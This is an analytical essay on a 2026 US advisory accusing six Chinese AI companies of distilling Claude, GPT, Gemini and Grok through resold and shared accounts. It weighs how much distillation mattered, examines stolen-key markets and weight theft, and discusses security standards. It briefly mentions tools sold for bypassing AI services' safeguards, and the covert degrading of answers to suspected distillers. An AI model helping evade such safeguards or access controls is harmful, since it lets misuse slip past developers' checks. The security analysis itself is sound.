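On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development.

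The companies allegedly reached the models through ordinary developer access, cloud providers and resellers, some of which were grey-market services that hid where requests came from. Staff also shared premium subscriptions, and automated systems switched to another route when a developer blocked one.

Anthropic has published more specific figures for Claude. The February figures come from its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and Lambert's summary of it. The latest figures come from its September threat report, as summarized in 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026).

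| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

Lawfare notes that OpenAI and Google also reported distillation of their models in February, including one campaign that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini.

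At least one detail in the advisory can't be right. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and both American models came out in August 2025 or later. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions of V3, but not in the period given. The agencies also say the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies inferred this without direct evidence.

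The agencies recommend three defences. Developers should look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They should subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, for example by including less reasoning. They should also share information with one another, cloud companies and resellers, because no single company sees all of a campaign that runs through several.

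Altering the answers reduces the thief's reward, as the bank's dye packs do. The agencies advise against telling the account holder, because a distiller who knew would switch accounts. But eSecurity Planet warns that heavy business use can look like distillation. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 0.5% of the honest ones. It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and about 50,000 honest ones, whose holders would then get worse answers without knowing why.

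### Replies from China

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In its reported statement, it defended distillation in general but didn't address the alleged fraudulent accounts. The foreign ministry dismissed the claims as smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

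The accused companies have said very little. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* records no reply from the three that Anthropic accused in February. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, reports that after Anthropic's September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek had not answered an inquiry made outside office hours. Anthropic's head of threat research told Bloomberg that Anthropic uses distillation to improve its own models but objects to its unauthorized use. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that American developers face lawsuits for training on other people's copyrighted work.

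### How much distillation explains

Lambert thinks distillation helps the Chinese companies but isn't crucial. In February he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150–400 billion tokens between them, far more than the 20 billion tokens of example answers used to train Olmo 3, an open model he worked on. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but that judgment now looks out of date because DeepSeek allegedly made 80 times as many in two weeks of July.

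Lambert's main reason for doubt is the way companies now train models. After learning from example answers, a model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers can't replace this stage. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that distillation matters less as companies do more reinforcement learning, though it is still useful for getting started in a new subject. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, similarly treats distilled answers as a cheap starting point. Zyphra itself distils other models because paying human experts is slower and more expensive.

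Other sources give distillation more credit. An article in Just Security argues that the apparent efficiency of Chinese developers did not come from engineering alone. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* cites Chinese papers as evidence of a deliberate effort to copy American models' reasoning ability, which is expensive to develop independently. The papers show that researchers wanted this ability, but they don't show how much of it the commercial models gained through distillation.

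Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) quotes a Moonshot employee's sarcastic reply that Fable 5 went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July, so the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. The employee left out that Anthropic was restoring access to Fable 5 at the beginning of July, after the US government lifted export controls on it, so some customers had already used the model. Lambert still thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, given the timing.

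Kimi K3 outperformed Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A White House memo in April said that models distilled without permission don't match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) answers in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer consistently true, and gives the cyber skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1 as an example. A model that outperforms the one it was supposedly distilled from must have gained some of its ability elsewhere, but distillation may still have contributed a lot.

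To measure the effect properly, a company would have to train the same model with and without the distilled answers. None of the accused companies appears to have published such a test. Distillation probably saved them time and money on particular skills, but the public evidence doesn't show that it was the core of their work.

A distilled model can cause harm that a secretly stolen copy wouldn't. Moonshot lets anyone download Kimi K3, including criminals, while an intelligence service would probably keep stolen weights to itself. But every improvement in free models also makes a frontier model less worth stealing.

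### Stolen and resold accounts

Many criminals seem content to use a model without stealing its weights. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud logins to run AI models and sold the access to others. It estimated that a victim could be billed up to $46,000 a day. Microsoft took legal action against a group it accused of using customers' stolen keys to sell access to its AI services, along with tools for bypassing the services' safeguards. The attackers who stole a key from METR also chose this kind of theft.

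A stolen account has advantages over stolen weights for a criminal. The victim pays for the processors, whereas someone with stolen weights has to rent or own a cluster. The account also gives access to new models as the developer releases them.

These cases can't show that criminals would refuse the weights if they could get them. Keys are much easier to steal, so they would turn up more often in crime reports even if every thief preferred a full copy. A group that uses a stolen key to get a model's help with break-ins also has to get past the safeguards, and the developer can close the account at any time. Such a group may prefer an open-weight model.

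The grey market Uren describes mostly serves people such as students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, who want ordinary access they can't buy in China. Resellers save money by exploiting free trial credits and sharing subscriptions, and some sell records of their customers' conversations to model makers for distillation. Stopping the distillers would therefore not shut down the market, which would keep producing material for distillation.

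An account with a model's developer is a poor substitute for stolen weights for anyone with secrets to protect. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude over ten days and showed them Claude's answers. One customer, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, had included internal code and working login credentials, so these went to an American company. An intelligence service would not want to risk exposing its own work in this way.

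### Know-how and less protected copies

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company that obtained techniques a year ahead of its own would need about 35% as much computing power to train an equally good model, so a $100 million training run would cost about $35 million. The company would benefit later than if it had stolen a model, but the techniques would also help it train future models.

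A competitor can legally gain a company's know-how by hiring its staff, although the staff may not take trade secrets with them. Higher pay at leading American companies limits such hiring. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs, and suggests that this helps explain why most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. Know-how can also be taken illegally. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the 2024 indictment of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, over AI trade secrets. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The stolen files concerned Google's chips and data-centre software, so limits on access to model weights would not have protected them.

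The closest substitute for a developer's weights is another set of weights, which might be on a customer's machines, at a cloud company or with a competitor. Both LLaMA and the Mistral model seem to have leaked through outsiders who had legitimate copies. A thief who steals weights from any of these places can run the model privately and remove its safeguards, so this option best suits an intelligence service. It is also the most likely to endanger other companies when a developer improves its security.

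### Displacement or a cheaper first choice

Very little of the alleged distillation looks like a response to better-guarded weights. Lambert notes that developers' terms of service had forbidden distillation for years. The agencies say DeepSeek's campaign began by late 2024, before Anthropic announced its limits on outgoing data in May 2025. The leading developers' security is reportedly still at or below SL3, so a capable state may still be able to steal the weights.

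The companies had other reasons to distil. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent developers do it because they lack good data, while large technology companies can use data from their other businesses. The later accusation against Alibaba, a large technology company, weakens this contrast. Lambert emphasizes the shortage of chips, since a company that pays for another model's answers is in effect renting extra computing power. Under either explanation, distillation is a cheap first choice that a company might make even if it had never considered stealing weights.

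Better evidence would come from comparing developers that improved their security at different times, as the Dutch study did with car models that got immobilisers in different years. Here is an invented example:

| Monthly exchanges by suspected distillers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A, which secured its weights | 4 million | 7 million |
| Developer B, which changed nothing | 4 million | 6 million |

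Distillation rose by 2 million exchanges at B, so perhaps 1 million of the 3 million increase at A was displaced from weight theft. The case would be stronger if the same groups had previously tried to steal A's weights and then stopped. If distillation were simply their first choice, it should follow new models and prices and not change particularly when A secured its weights. SecureWorld reports a detail from the advisory that fits this second pattern: MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

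Even good figures on distillation could mislead. A developer that improves its security will probably also get better at detecting distillation, which would make distillation seem to increase. Thieves blocked at developer A might start distilling developer B's model, which would raise B's figure and hide the shift from theft to distillation. The necessary records of attempted thefts, where they exist, belong to companies and intelligence agencies that rarely publish them.

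Displacement could also run in the opposite direction, because a company that had relied on distillation would have more reason to steal weights if developers made distillation much harder. Uren expects the grey market to adjust to anything short of an outright ban, so this may not happen soon. Still, a developer should secure its weights before it restricts distillation.

### Common standards and shared protection

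Suppose five developers have equally good models, and a thief knows that the chances of stealing them are 2%, 3%, 3%, 5% and 20%. The thief will attack the fifth developer. Halving the risk at the other four would leave the thief's best chance at 20%, while reducing the fifth developer's risk to 5% would lower it to 5%. The first four still have good reasons to protect themselves, but the public gains much more from improvements at the fifth.

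The main argument for minimum standards is that, without them, the risk displaced from better-protected developers falls on the least protected one and on anyone harmed by misuse of its model. That developer may also underinvest in security, because it doesn't pay for most of the harm a stolen model does to other people.

It would make more sense to base a standard's requirements on a model's dangerous abilities and its lead over free alternatives than on company size, since a small company can hold a very capable model. The requirements should also cover hosts and customers who hold copies. Strict rules would be expensive for small developers and might drive some out of the market. If the standard required everyone to use the same chip or software, a single flaw could expose them all. American rules would not bind developers elsewhere, although this matters less where the strongest models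 are already free to download.

One developer's security work can also protect other developers. If a developer finds a flaw in a chip or cloud service and the supplier fixes it, every customer can benefit. If a developer identifies a reseller's fraudulent accounts and shares the details, competitors can look for the same people.

American developers have started to cooperate against distillation, in what Bloomberg, cited in an analysis from Fudan University, called a "rare collaboration". The analysis also notes that the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an information-sharing centre. ASIS International reports that the White House also plans to tell companies about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate. According to SecureWorld, the September advisory doesn't specify who would organize the sharing or what legal protection the companies would have. Uren doubts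 that sharing information will do much against a profitable grey market. Sharing may be more useful for protecting weights, because once developers are warned about a flaw in a widely used chip, they all know what to fix, whereas a banned distiller can open another account.
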